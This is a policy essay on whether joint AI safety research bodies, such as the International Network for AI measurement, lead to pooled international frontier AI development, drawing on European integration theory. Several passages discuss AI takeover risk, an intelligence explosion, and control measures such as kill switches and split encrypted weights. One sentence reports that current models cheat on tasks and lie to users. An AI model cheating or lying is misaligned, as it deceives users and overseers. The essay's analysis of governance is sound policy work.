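# Joint AI safety research institutes: stepping stone to pooled AI development, or substitute for it?

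## Joint safety research and pooled development: what each would be

A joint AI safety research institute is a body that several governments run or fund together to study how to make AI safe and to test companies' AI systems. It does not build frontier models, the AI models at or near the most capable level yet reached. Pooled development is a much larger project in which several states build frontier AI themselves, under shared control. Since Britain hosted the first AI safety summit in 2023, governments have taken small steps towards joint safety research, but pooled development has only been proposed.

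The case for international safety research or pooled development starts from two problems described in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). Misuse and accidents cross borders, so a state that regulates only its own companies is still exposed to risks from companies elsewhere. States also hesitate to regulate their own companies strictly because they fear losing ground to rivals. Safety research helps reduce the exposure, since any country can adopt a better test or safeguard. It does much less to reduce the rivalry, which is the starting point for most arguments for pooled development.

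### Two models from 2023

Ho and ten co-authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities listed eight functions that international AI bodies might perform and grouped them into four model institutions. A commission of experts would assess risks, and a governance organisation would set standards. The other two correspond roughly to joint safety research and pooled development.

The "AI Safety Project" would do large-scale technical research on ways to measure dangerous capabilities, training methods that make systems more reliable, and procedures for releasing them safely. It would have its own engineers and a large amount of computing power, and it would recruit leading researchers from around the world. Companies would own the models it studies, so the Project would have to negotiate access to them.

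The Project's main weakness is that its researchers would need deep access to companies' models. A researcher with that access could copy a model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that make up the model) or learn enough about its design to reproduce it, so companies have strong commercial reasons to refuse. Some research needs less sensitive access. Evaluators can design tests and probe for weaknesses through the ordinary interface that customers use. People who study a model's inner workings need the weights, but may be able to work on an older, less sensitive model. Ho and colleagues also worry that a Project that hired the best safety researchers would take them away from the companies that build frontier models, and safety research may go better close to where models are built. They suggest letting researchers hold posts in both places.

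The "Frontier AI Collaborative" would be an international partnership of governments and companies that acquires or develops cutting-edge AI systems and distributes them. Its precedents include Gavi, the vaccine alliance, and the Atomic Development Authority, a body proposed in the 1940s to control nuclear technology internationally but never created. The Collaborative would need money from its members, technology from the leading developers, and security good enough to keep the model weights from leaking. One purpose would be to serve countries that commercial developers neglect. A more speculative purpose is to calm an AI race, because falling behind would matter less to any single state if a neutral coalition held powerful systems. But wide access conflicts with tight control, and the Collaborative might have to exclude states that would put its technology to military use.

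The Collaborative counts as pooled development only in its ambitious version, in which it develops AI itself. If it only bought access from a private company on behalf of poorer countries, it would be pooling purchasing power. The Safety Project does not have to be a body of states, since companies and civil society could run it with or without governments.

Ho and colleagues rate each function against several objectives, and for managing geopolitical risk they give safety research a "no" and frontier development a "maybe". If they are right, a safety institute does a different job from a pooled project, rather than the same job on a smaller scale. They think a Collaborative would probably do safety research anyway, and with extra resources could easily become a world-leading Safety Project. They do not discuss whether a Safety Project could grow into a Collaborative.

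### "CERN for AI"

Advocates of both arrangements invoke CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. Ho and colleagues model their Safety Project on CERN and the international fusion project ITER, and would leave the building of frontier models to others. *Building CERN for AI*, an early 2025 blueprint from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, uses the name for an institution that would train large models of its own. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, cites CERN more loosely, in support of an international scientific consensus on which governments could base policy.

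"CERN for AI" can describe either joint safety research or pooled development because CERN both builds the largest machines in its field and publishes what it learns from them. Particle colliders aren't sold, but the largest AI systems are also commercial and military products, so anyone who proposes a CERN for AI has to say whether its members will build them. A politician's support for a "CERN for AI" is weak evidence of which arrangement the politician wants.

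### What exists: the International Network

The nearest thing to a joint safety research institute is a group of national AI safety institutes and similar government offices, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. According to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), the network's founding document is a statement of intent from the Seoul summit of May 2024. Germany and Italy also signed the statement but are not separate members, and Kenya became the tenth member.

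The group first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), and its mission statement describes the members as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety and help governments understand the risks. The members agreed on four areas of work, which appear in the launch fact sheet from NIST (2024), the American standards agency:

- research on AI safety;
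- best practices for testing and evaluating models;
- common approaches, for example to interpreting test results;
- global inclusion and the sharing of information.

The United States was the first chair. Governments and foundations also pledged a little over $11 million for research on synthetic content (AI-generated text, images and sound), but there was no common fund. South Korea committed $1.8 million a year through its own institute's programme, Australia paid through its national science agency, and the Knight Foundation promised $3 million to support scholarship on the shared agenda.

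The members' most substantial common work is a series of three joint tests. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, in November 2024, on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had already released for anyone to download. They tested its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and whether it invented things that were not in the text it was given. The most useful lesson was that small differences in how testers set up a test could change its result.

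Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second test, which examined whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The United States is not listed as a participant in the second or third test, although American representatives attended a meeting of the Network's directors in July 2025, according to the department.

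The third and largest test, whose results came out that month, covered agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks using software tools, with little supervision. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* describes the design. In the part that Singapore led, two models faced about 1,500 tasks with about 1,200 tools in nine languages, and testers looked for leaks of sensitive information and for help with fraud. The better model passed at most about 57% of the tasks in any language and the other about 35%. The best pairings of model and risk reached 60 to 70%, compared with about 99% in an earlier exercise on conversation, though the testers warn that the models and topics differed and the dataset was small. Two further models judged the agents' behaviour and disagreed with human reviewers about 23% and 28% of the time, usually because they were too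 lenient.

The other part concerned hacking. Offices in Britain, Australia and the EU ran two open-source models on public benchmarks, and five members split the reading of the transcripts. Raising the amount of text an agent could process from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens brought almost no additional successes. Findings like this help people who design tests, but a government can learn little from them about whether a given product is safe. The testers withheld the models' names and said their main concern was method.

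In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the group's name (MLex, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'*, 2025). The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a response to evolving priorities and announces Britain's new role as coordinator. The agenda also narrowed, from four areas in 2024, with safety research listed first, to strengthening the science of evaluation by February 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which gives the members' description of this newer task, lists eight points of agreement, such as stating an evaluation's purpose before running it. It also lists five open questions, including how much evaluators should reveal about their methods when the details could help someone do harm.

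The Network has kept working at this level. Its members met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first joint guidance, which the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. The guidance advises independent evaluators on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full ability, and keeping records. Guidance on agents is to follow.

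The Network is a forum and falls far short of a joint institute. The researchers, computers and budgets for its projects belong to the national offices, which divide up each job and combine the results. It measures models and writes advice about measuring them, but it has no programme for making them safer on the scale that Ho and colleagues envisaged. Membership also does not give access to the models that matter most.

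In the autumn of 2026, Washington asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until American authorities had reviewed them, according to a Bloomberg report carried in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* (2026) and confirmed by a British official. The institute is the best-funded government body of its kind and coordinates the Network. About two weeks later, the Telegraph reported that the administration had withdrawn the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), though neither the companies nor Trump's representatives had commented. Even if that is right, British access still depends on the companies' consent and Washington's tolerance, and the Network's other members are in no stronger position.

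### Three proposals for pooled development

The proposals for pooled development differ most in whom they would bring together. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, propose joining the two main rivals. They argue that AI disarmament would deprive both countries of too much in medicine, science and wealth, but that a finished model costs almost nothing to copy, so two states that shared their best models would have no reason to race. A bare promise to share would not be credible, because either side could secretly build a better model. They therefore want to merge a leading American laboratory with a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and have both governments channel their AI investment into it until it is the best in the world. It would train one base model and adapt it into American and Chinese versions. The two countries would also split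 inference compute, the computing power that runs finished models, roughly equally. The plan does not ban rival national projects, so each side's confidence depends on the joint laboratory staying ahead.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a coalition of democracies, built around the United States, to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that ran communications satellites from the 1960s. Its founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, together with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the supply of advanced chips. China could join later.

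Members would stop training frontier models outside the project. The project would contract the work to one or more companies and pay for much larger training runs than they would otherwise attempt. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as whether to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. To guard against an American takeover, every founder's leadership would have access to kill switches for the data centres, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights. The author calls the note work in progress and does not plan to pursue it further.

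The Centre for Future Generations proposes a European institution whose first members would be the EU, its close neighbours in the European Economic Area, and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. It would be set up as a form of public partnership that already exists in EU law. The first three years would cost €30–35 billion, roughly three thousand times what governments and foundations pledged for synthetic-content research at the Network's launch. The institution would fund outside teams for most research and keep sensitive work in-house. It would also train general-purpose models, though it might not reach the frontier for some years. At least a quarter of its computing and staff spending would go to foundational research, including interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. A joint safety institute that began training its own models might look much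 like this.

Many of the governments in these plans already test AI together. Of the nine founding countries in Forethought's plan, six belong to the Network, Germany and the Netherlands take part through the European Union, and only New Zealand is outside. The route Forethought sketches does not involve the Network. It begins with advocacy inside the United States and a coalition of other democracies that then bargains with Washington. China, one of the two partners in Goldstein and Salib's proposed laboratory, is not in the Network. For the governments that do take part, does joint safety research lead to pooled development, block it, or do neither?

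## What makes an institute a stepping stone or a substitute

A joint safety institute is a stepping stone if it makes pooled AI development more likely, and a substitute if it makes pooling less likely. Both definitions depend on what would have happened without the institute, which nobody can observe. If governments would have pooled their AI development anyway, the institute did not cause the pooling, even though it came first. An institute may also be neither, answering each crisis with marginal changes and otherwise staying as it is. The political scientist Philippe Schmitter called this outcome encapsulation.

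Whether an institute is a stepping stone or a substitute depends on what governments would have done without it. It could make pooling more likely than if they had done nothing together, but less likely than if they had spent the same years negotiating a treaty. The answer also depends on the period considered. An institute that delays a pooled project by ten years but makes it more likely in the end is a substitute over five years and a stepping stone over thirty. People who expect AGI soon will care mostly about the shorter period.

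An institute could also lead to something other than pooled development. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches a path from the International Network to an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. National institutes would test new models and share methods through the Network, and governments would agree on common safeguards at the AI summits. The agency would then check whether companies kept to the safeguards, first through published documents and remote monitoring, and eventually by auditing data centres. The paper also proposes an allied project to build frontier AI, but as a separate institution.

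*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes another path, which starts with confidence-building and transparency measures between states and ends in a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. A joint safety institute would fit the early stages of this path as well as it fits the path to an inspection agency. It could make inspections or a halt more likely while making pooled development less likely.

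### Why the order of events proves little

If several governments set up an institute and pool their AI development eight years later, the same cause may have produced both. A serious AI accident, for example, could frighten governments into setting up an institute within months and a pooled project after longer negotiations. The accident would have pushed them towards pooling even without the institute.

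The governments may also have been inclined to pool AI development from the start. States that trust one another would sensibly begin with research, which is cheap and easy to withdraw from. The founding states Forethought proposes overlap heavily with the Network's members, but Forethought chose them for their intelligence-sharing and their place in the chip supply chain. If those states did pool their AI development, these older ties would explain it at least as well as their joint testing.

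An early body can also have little power until politics changes. The IAEA's first safeguards, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, covered only research reactors and small power reactors. In 1965 the agency had narrow powers and seemed unlikely to gain more. Governments did not settle on its model inspection agreement until the early 1970s, thirteen years after its founding, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. By then the Non-Proliferation Treaty had come into force and needed inspectors. Having the agency in place probably helped, since governments did not have to start an inspectorate from nothing, but they might have built one anyway to enforce the treaty.

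Forethought wants a design for an international AGI project ready in case some event suddenly changes political sentiment. A dormant safety institute could then supply staff and procedures. But ministers under pressure to act could also increase the institute's budget instead of starting the project.

How a pooled project came about, or why it didn't, is better evidence of the institute's effect than which body came first. If a pooled project took over the institute's staff, secure computers or legal agreements, and earlier talks had failed for lack of them, the institute probably helped. If ministers rejected a specific pooling proposal and cited the institute as the reason, it probably hindered pooling, though politicians sometimes give a convenient reason for a decision they have already made.

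### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that pooled development would be worth 100 units of whatever governments care about, the institute's own research is worth 3, and the chance of pooling without the institute is 10%. The institute's total value is then 3 plus 100 times the change it makes to the chance of pooling.

Suppose an institute's research is worth 3, pooled development is worth 100, and the chance of pooling without the institute is 10%. If the institute raises that chance to 15%, its value is 3 + 5 = 8, mostly from pooling. If it lowers the chance to 6%, its value is 3 − 4 = −1, so governments would have done better without it even though its research was useful.

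The institute breaks even if it lowers the chance of pooling by 3 percentage points. An institute that lowers the chance from 10% to 8% is a substitute but still has a net value of 1, so a substitute can be worth founding. The more valuable the research, the more substitution a government can accept. If the research were worth 10, the institute would break even after ruling out pooling.

The example leaves out any effect the institute might have on how well a pooled project would work. If the institute's tests and safeguards made such a project worth 120 instead of 100, that would add 2 to the institute's value, because pooling has a 10% chance of happening. An institute could therefore add value by improving a pooled project, even if it didn't make pooling more likely.

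The same numbers imply that one historical case can teach us little. Suppose we know that an institute either raised the chance of pooling to 15% or lowered it to 6%. Pooling is two and a half times as likely if the institute raised the chance. Usually, though, governments will not pool, and the chance of that is 85% if the institute helped and 94% if it harmed. The lack of a pooled project after a research body is therefore, by itself, almost no evidence of substitution.

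All of this assumes that pooled development is good. If it is harmful, with a value of −100, the answer flips:

| Effect of the institute on the chance of pooling | Pooling is worth 100 | Pooling is worth −100 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 10% to 15% | 3 + 5 = 8 | 3 − 5 = −2 |
| Falls from 10% to 6% | 3 − 4 = −1 | 3 + 4 = 7 |

A government that thinks pooled development dangerous should welcome an institute that takes its place and be wary of one that leads to it.

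### Whether pooled development is desirable

Forethought tentatively argues that an international AGI project would be better than the realistic alternatives. A project run by the United States alone would give one government control of the technology, whereas several governments could check one another and reduce the risk of a dictatorship built on AI. A coalition might also have a larger lead over its rivals and more room to pause at dangerous moments. Regulated private companies would race one another, leaving them less time than a single project would have to deal with misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend. A project led by the United Nations would have more legitimacy and a better chance of including China, but Forethought thinks it would be less feasible and would concede more to authoritarian states.

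The worry about dictatorship is greatest if there is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research, speeding up further progress. According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), whoever runs the first AGI project would choose its systems' goals. If AGI then led quickly to superintelligence, the project could gain an overwhelming advantage over every other state and effectively become a world government. Forethought would rather have several democracies in that position, under an explicitly temporary agreement, than one government or a chief executive. It offers this as one consideration among many.

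Forethought also warns that an international project would be more bureaucratic than a national one, could fall behind competitors or blunder, and would find it harder to keep secrets because it would have more participants. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough research note, tentatively opposed centralising Western development because a single project concentrates power. The later proposal divides control among governments, which answers this objection only if the checks can restrain a member with 52% of the votes.

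In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the philosopher William MacAskill says he has become more hesitant about the proposal since he first drafted it. He now thinks a software-only intelligence explosion is more likely to be fairly muted, and ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to solve alignment. Both changes make private development look less dangerous.

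The value of pooling also depends on who takes part. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* ranks private, national and US-led allied projects on seven properties. The allied project comes first on five, including safety, legitimacy and peacefulness, second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are the author's judgements, not measurements. The paper also calls a joint American and Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable, because of the risk of espionage and the military uses of AI, whereas Goldstein and Salib conclude the opposite.

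Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think joint development would be unsafe whoever took part. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. On the book's website, *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely* replies to supporters of a joint project that nobody has the technical ability to build such AI safely. It compares the project to a collaboration of alchemists, who could not turn lead into gold however well they worked together.

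Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give technical grounds for the same view. An AI system's behaviour comes from billions or trillions of weights set in training, and nobody can say with certainty from those weights why a system made a choice or how it would act in an unfamiliar situation. Current models still cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' best efforts to prevent it. Scher and colleagues expect alignment to be much harder for superintelligence, where people might not be able to recover from a mistake.

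Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that a joint project would stop in time. Its leaders might see approving research as their job, and they would have to refuse thousands of proposals over decades while scientists promised a cure for cancer. The operators at Chernobyl went ahead with a safety test in 1986 after three earlier attempts, and NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger after three delays. The two cases show that embarrassment can push people into a fatal decision, but not how often it does, because nobody writes disaster reports about cancelled tests. Yudkowsky and Soares say they are less sure about institutions than about AI. Companies with investors to satisfy would feel the same pressure, so this is a weaker argument against pooling than against building at all.

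The dispute depends largely on how hard alignment is. MacAskill debated this with Rob Bensinger, who defends the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in the comments on Bensinger's post *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MacAskill thinks the risk of an AI takeover is between 1% and 40%, and has given 1–10% as his own range. He hopes that people, helped by AI systems of roughly human ability, can align each slightly stronger generation in turn. Bensinger answers that researchers' fixes look convincing but fail under pressure, and that slower progress would help only in the way that having ten years instead of one would help an alchemist. MacAskill sees no case for being so confident that only a global moratorium would make a difference. Both would like governments to be able to monitor the computing power that AI developers use.

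If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the harm done by pooled development depends on what it replaces. They expect a race to superintelligence to end in the same catastrophe, so pooling changes little if a race is the alternative. It does great harm if it replaces a halt. They point out that a joint project would have enough time only if superintelligence development were banned everywhere else. A world able to enforce that ban could probably enforce a halt too.

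The two camps would set very different legal limits on training runs. Scher and colleagues would prohibit any run that uses more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations). Forethought's draft treaty would require approval only above 10²⁷, a thousand times higher, and its project would go on to build superintelligence.

Supporters of a halt leave room for pooled development later. Scher and colleagues list a globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for lifting restrictions, along with an alignment field with a record of success over many years. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) also considers a global project as a condition for ending limits. Such a project could leave more room for safety research and give the public more control, but it would need unprecedented coordination and might create a very powerful body. On this view, a joint institute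 is helpful if its research makes AI development safe, but harmful if it makes development happen sooner.

A government that cannot settle the dispute can still use the worked example. If it thinks pooling is equally likely to be worth 100 or −100, pooling has an expected value of zero, so the institute is worth 3 whether it raises or lowers the chance of pooling. The institute that raises this chance to 15% is worth founding if the government thinks pooling is more than 20% likely to be good. The institute that lowers it to 6% is worth founding if the government thinks pooling is less than 87.5% likely to be good.

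The government should found either institute anywhere between those figures. But if pooling were worth 1,000 or −1,000, the range would shrink to between 47% and about 54%. The higher someone thinks the stakes of pooled development are, the less the institute's own research matters to the decision to found it.

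## The theory of spillover

The hope that a joint safety institute will grow into pooled development relies on some version of a theory that political scientists built to explain European integration. Its central idea is spillover, in which governments that cooperate on one task come under pressure to cooperate on others or to give their common body more authority. The original case was the European Coal and Steel Community, which Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany formed in 1952 to create a common market for coal and steel. By 1958 the same six countries had also set up the European Economic Community (EEC), which covered the economy as a whole, and Euratom, for nuclear energy.

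### From Mitrany to Haas and Lindberg

In the 1940s the political theorist David Mitrany argued that governments should hand practical tasks to international agencies staffed by experts. Under his theory, called functionalism, each agency's task would determine its form and scope. According to *Neo-Neo-Functionalism* (Schmitter, 2002), Mitrany expected people who benefited from the agencies to transfer some of their loyalty to them, which would make further cooperation easier, until the agencies commanded more loyalty than national governments did.

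Functionalism explained little about politics. If experts could not manage a problem, functionalists could not explain which solution governments chose, or why. Malamud (2005), in *Spillover in European and South American Integration*, describes neofunctionalism as an attempt to fix this. Its founders, the political scientists Ernst Haas and Leon Lindberg, kept Mitrany's interest in technical work and small steps, but added lobbies, politicians and officials with interests of their own. Haas studied the Coal and Steel Community in *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), and Lindberg studied the EEC in a 1963 book.

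*Neofunctionalism* (Niemann and Schmitter, 2009) sets out several ways in which the new theory differed from Mitrany's. Haas and Lindberg expected common institutions to gradually escape their creators' control, because the people who work in them want them to have more power. They focused on elites and assumed that the public would go along. They also thought that people pursue their own interests but can change their minds about what those interests are, for example by working in a common institution.

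Haas and Lindberg disagreed about how deep the change would go. In Haas's definition, political actors in several countries would shift their loyalties, expectations and political activities towards a new centre. Lindberg's definition left out loyalties. A steel company that lobbies the Community instead of its own government, because the Community now sets the rules, has changed its expectations and activities without necessarily feeling any attachment to Europe. Haas never required people to give up their national loyalties, and in *The Study of Regional Integration* (1970) he dropped the shift of loyalties from his definition, accepting a criticism by the political scientist Joseph Nye.

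Lindberg's version of spillover would be easier for a joint safety institute to achieve. AI companies could come to treat the institute's evaluations as authoritative, and ministries could plan around them, without anyone involved becoming less patriotic.

### Functional spillover

Functional spillover occurs when governments cannot achieve their original aim without integrating something else. After the six countries removed trade barriers on coal and steel, a government could still hamper the new market through its national transport rules. The six therefore had to accept a market that worked badly or start making transport policy together. Common transport policy could then create a need for further common policies, and so on. Haas at first thought this process more or less automatic, and he predicted a European political community before the end of the EEC's twelve-year transitional period.

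Later versions of the theory treat spillover as less automatic. Niemann and Schmitter argue that functional pressure leads to spillover only when decision-makers find it compelling, which is more likely if they care a lot about the original aim and achieving it depends heavily on cooperation in another area. Their example is the removal of border controls inside the European Union. A country that stops checking travellers at its own border relies on its neighbours to check them at the outer one, so governments concluded they needed common policies on visas and asylum. Some scholars thought this need was overstated, since Europe's internal borders had always been porous, but governments believed in it and acted on it.

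Governments can also anticipate spillover and refuse the first step. In the 1996–97 negotiations on the Treaty of Amsterdam, several saw benefits in extending the common trade policy to services. Some feared that the European Commission, the Community's executive, would then use its trade powers to regulate services inside member states. This fear helped defeat the extension. A government that opposes pooled AI development could refuse to join a safety institute for the same reason.

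The number of possible links between tasks grows faster than the number of tasks. With *n* tasks there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so four tasks have six possible links and eight have 28. The political scientist Paul Pierson used this arithmetic to explain why spillover might speed up as integration proceeds. Many of the possible links will not matter, but a body with a single task still seems a poor place for spillover to start.

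Some tasks also expand more easily than others. In *International Integration*, Haas, Hanreider and colleagues describe the ideal task as close to people's economic welfare, specific at the outset, and impossible to complete without new powers. Uniform road signs are specific but too trivial to lead to further integration. By the time they wrote, defence and armaments had spilled over less than common markets, and cultural programmes and human rights had produced little integration.

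By these standards, testing AI models is a middling candidate for spillover. It is specific and matters far more than road signs, but governments can publish guidance on testing without giving a common body any power. An institute would come under more pressure if it had to deliver something that required new powers, such as assurance that every frontier model had passed its tests. Even then, it would need authority over companies, and any need to build models together would have to come from the technology itself.

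### Political and cultivated spillover

Functional pressure has an effect only when people act on it. Political spillover is the pressure from national elites who conclude that their own governments cannot solve their problems. In the Coal and Steel Community, industrialists, dealers and trade unions found that a common authority now made decisions that affected them. They formed associations across borders, while their ties with allies at home weakened. They also began to want closely related industries under the common rules. Political parties wanted more control over the technocrats, which was another reason to strengthen the common institutions.

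Haas focused mainly on these private groups, and Lindberg on civil servants. The EEC's committees brought thousands of national officials into regular contact, and Lindberg expected them to get used to looking for common solutions. Researchers have studied separately whether such contact changes officials' loyalties. Niemann and Schmitter caution that the effect takes time and weakens when an issue becomes politically controversial or when members distrust one another.

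Business helped bring about the single European market of the late 1980s and early 1990s. Companies could see the advantage of one set of rules over twelve, and the European Round Table of Industrialists, a lobby of large firms, pressed governments for it. But interest groups can also oppose integration. Lieber, who tested the theory on British policy towards European unity, found interest groups unfavourable to it for both organisational and economic reasons.

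The staff of a common institution can also promote integration themselves, a process scholars later called cultivated spillover. This was the job of the High Authority, the executive of the Coal and Steel Community, and of the Commission in the EEC. Governments bargaining alone often settle for whatever the least willing will accept. A mediator with its own standing can put together a package in which each government concedes something and gains something else. Haas observed that such packages almost always gave some agency a larger mandate.

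Schmitter concedes that the Commission played this part only sporadically, depending on who was its president and which governments supported him. At Amsterdam it was divided, demanded too much, had few allies and achieved very little.

The early history of European integration fits all of these mechanisms, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that the founders wanted a united Europe from the start. Haas himself described Jean Monnet, the French official who inspired the Coal and Steel Community, as a federalist in his aims. Monnet preferred common policies to constitutional conventions because he expected the policies to create groups that would want more integration. If the same people planned the first step and the later ones, the success of the later steps is weaker evidence of spillover. The International Network has no obvious equivalent of such a plan, since its agreed work does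 not include building AI.

### Where spillover stopped

In 1965 the French president, Charles de Gaulle, withdrew his representatives from the EEC's main decision-making meetings and effectively paralysed the Community. The "empty chair" crisis lasted into 1966. Neofunctionalists had assumed that leaders mostly sought economic welfare and moved in small steps, but de Gaulle cared more about French sovereignty. Haas responded by adding the "dramatic political actor" to the theory, but he didn't say when one would appear.

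Malamud notes that France then had the closest thing to a presidential system in the Community. He thinks presidents have more freedom than prime ministers to disrupt integration, and observes that Margaret Thatcher never did comparable damage. One French president is weak evidence for a general rule. Still, any pooled project among allies would depend on the United States, where a president can change course quickly. The reported US reversal over British access to new American models is a small example.

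Slower growth in the 1970s also hurt the theory. Critics argued that spillover worked only in good economic times, because governments facing unemployment became defensive and less willing to choose common solutions. In the mid-1970s Haas declared regional integration theory obsolescent and proposed that scholars study interdependence more widely. He repeated the verdict in 2001, but in an introduction to the 2004 edition of *The Uniting of Europe* he judged that revised versions had revived the tradition and that it was no longer obsolescent.

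Haas had reason to soften his position. European integration revived in the mid-1980s, and neofunctionalists could argue that de Gaulle had only delayed it. That defence is less useful to people who want pooled AI development soon, because the EEC followed the Coal and Steel Community within six years but the next major advance took about three decades. Schmitter admits that functional interdependence took longer to take effect than he and his colleagues had expected, partly because groups found it hard to organise across borders.

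Euratom is a closer parallel to AI than coal and steel, because it dealt with a new technology that had both commercial and military uses. Its origins look like spillover, since according to Haas and colleagues, governments created it partly because the Coal and Steel Community had been unable to resolve a major European fuel crisis. But Euratom did not merge its members' national reactor programmes. One plausible reason is that a large country could build reactors alone, whereas no country can create a common market alone. If so, Euratom is a discouraging precedent for pooled AI development, since the United States and China can each build frontier models by themselves. Middle-sized countries, which can't easily do so, have more reason to pool.

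### Schmitter's seven outcomes

Schmitter, a former student of Haas, gave up the idea that integration must advance. In *A Revised Theory of Regional Integration* (1970), he treated it as a series of crises, each of which leads governments to reconsider what they want from their common body. They can change its scope, meaning the range of tasks it handles, and its level, meaning how much authority it has. Hansen (1973), in *European Integration*, quotes the seven strategies Schmitter thought governments could choose from. The last column of the table below applies each one to a joint safety institute.

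| Outcome | Scope | Level | What might happen to a joint safety institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spillover | Rises | Rises | It starts building models and gains authority over its members' own projects |
| Spill-around | Rises | Stays about the same | It takes on more subjects, but members still decide everything |
| Buildup | Stays the same | Rises | It still only tests models, but can require companies to submit them |
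| Retrench | Falls | Rises | It drops most subjects and gains a stronger say over one, such as biological weapons |
| Muddle-about | Rises | Falls | Its staff discuss more subjects but decide less |
| Spill-back | Falls | Falls | Members take back its tasks and powers, and may close it |
| Encapsulation | Stays about the same | Stays about the same | It updates its guidance and otherwise carries on |

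"About the same" stands for what Schmitter called the zone of indifference, a range of changes too small for members to mind.

Only spillover would turn an institute itself into a pooled development project. Buildup would make it more like an inspection agency. A pooled project might also begin as a new organisation with many of the same members, as the EEC did alongside the Coal and Steel Community. Schmitter came to think that he and his colleagues had been wrong to expect every new power to go to the same body. An institute that helped bring about a separate project would still be a stepping stone, even if its own scope and level never changed.

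The International Network's record is closest to encapsulation, because its members have kept it going with marginal changes. Its agenda has narrowed, and this reduction in scope leans towards spill-back, but the members never gave the Network authority over themselves, so they have had almost none to take back.

### Why encapsulation is the likeliest

Schmitter called his reasoning the hypothesis of natural entropy. Governments set up a common body for a limited purpose. When problems arise, they look for the smallest change that will meet their common aims, and then try to protect the body from further disturbance. Its clients become satisfied with its services and do not want to risk them for something larger and less certain. Contact changes the outlook of only a small group of officials, who are attached to established procedures. Outsiders get used to the arrangement.

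In Schmitter's model, governments that think they get a fair return from a joint body have no reason to reconsider their strategy, so an institute can fail to grow because it does its job well. Moderately dissatisfied governments may want to give the body new tasks or more resources, while very dissatisfied ones tend to withdraw. A safety institute would therefore be most likely to expand if its members found it useful but inadequate, for example if its tests kept revealing dangers that it had no power to address.

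Schmitter pointed to the hundreds, perhaps thousands, of international bodies that provide a service and never transform their members. He didn't count how many had a chance to expand and declined it, so the observation supports his view but doesn't give a probability. He expected spillover to become the most likely response once a body has come through its early crises and its rules matter to people in the member states. By his count, the European Union had passed through as many as five cycles of crisis and response by 2002 without becoming encapsulated. It was also the only organisation he thought could plausibly become a political community in this way.

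### The conditions, among allies and between rivals

When neofunctionalists applied their theory outside Western Europe, they learned which conditions they had taken for granted. The members of the European Community were all democracies, and their citizens could organise freely within and across borders. NATO handled their external security. The members had given their common institutions real powers, including a court whose rulings bound governments. An institute run by allies and one run by the United States and China would meet these conditions to very different degrees.

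**Democratic members.** In a democracy, people who lose money because a common market is incomplete can press ministers to complete it. The governments in the International Network are mostly democracies, though Singapore, where one party has governed since before independence, fits less well. China does not meet this condition. Haas and colleagues thought that members of open elites could join international bodies without feeling they had betrayed their followers, but that totalitarian elites could not.

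Some kinds of common authority do not require democracy, however. *Grand Theories of Integration and the Challenges of Comparative Regionalism* (Börzel and Risse, 2019) compares regional organisations around the world by how far members pool decisions or delegate them. The League of Arab States scored highly, partly because it uses majority votes on some matters and has an investment court. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, to which China and Russia belong, scored among the lowest. When authoritarian governments do share authority, it is probably not because domestic groups have pushed them into it.

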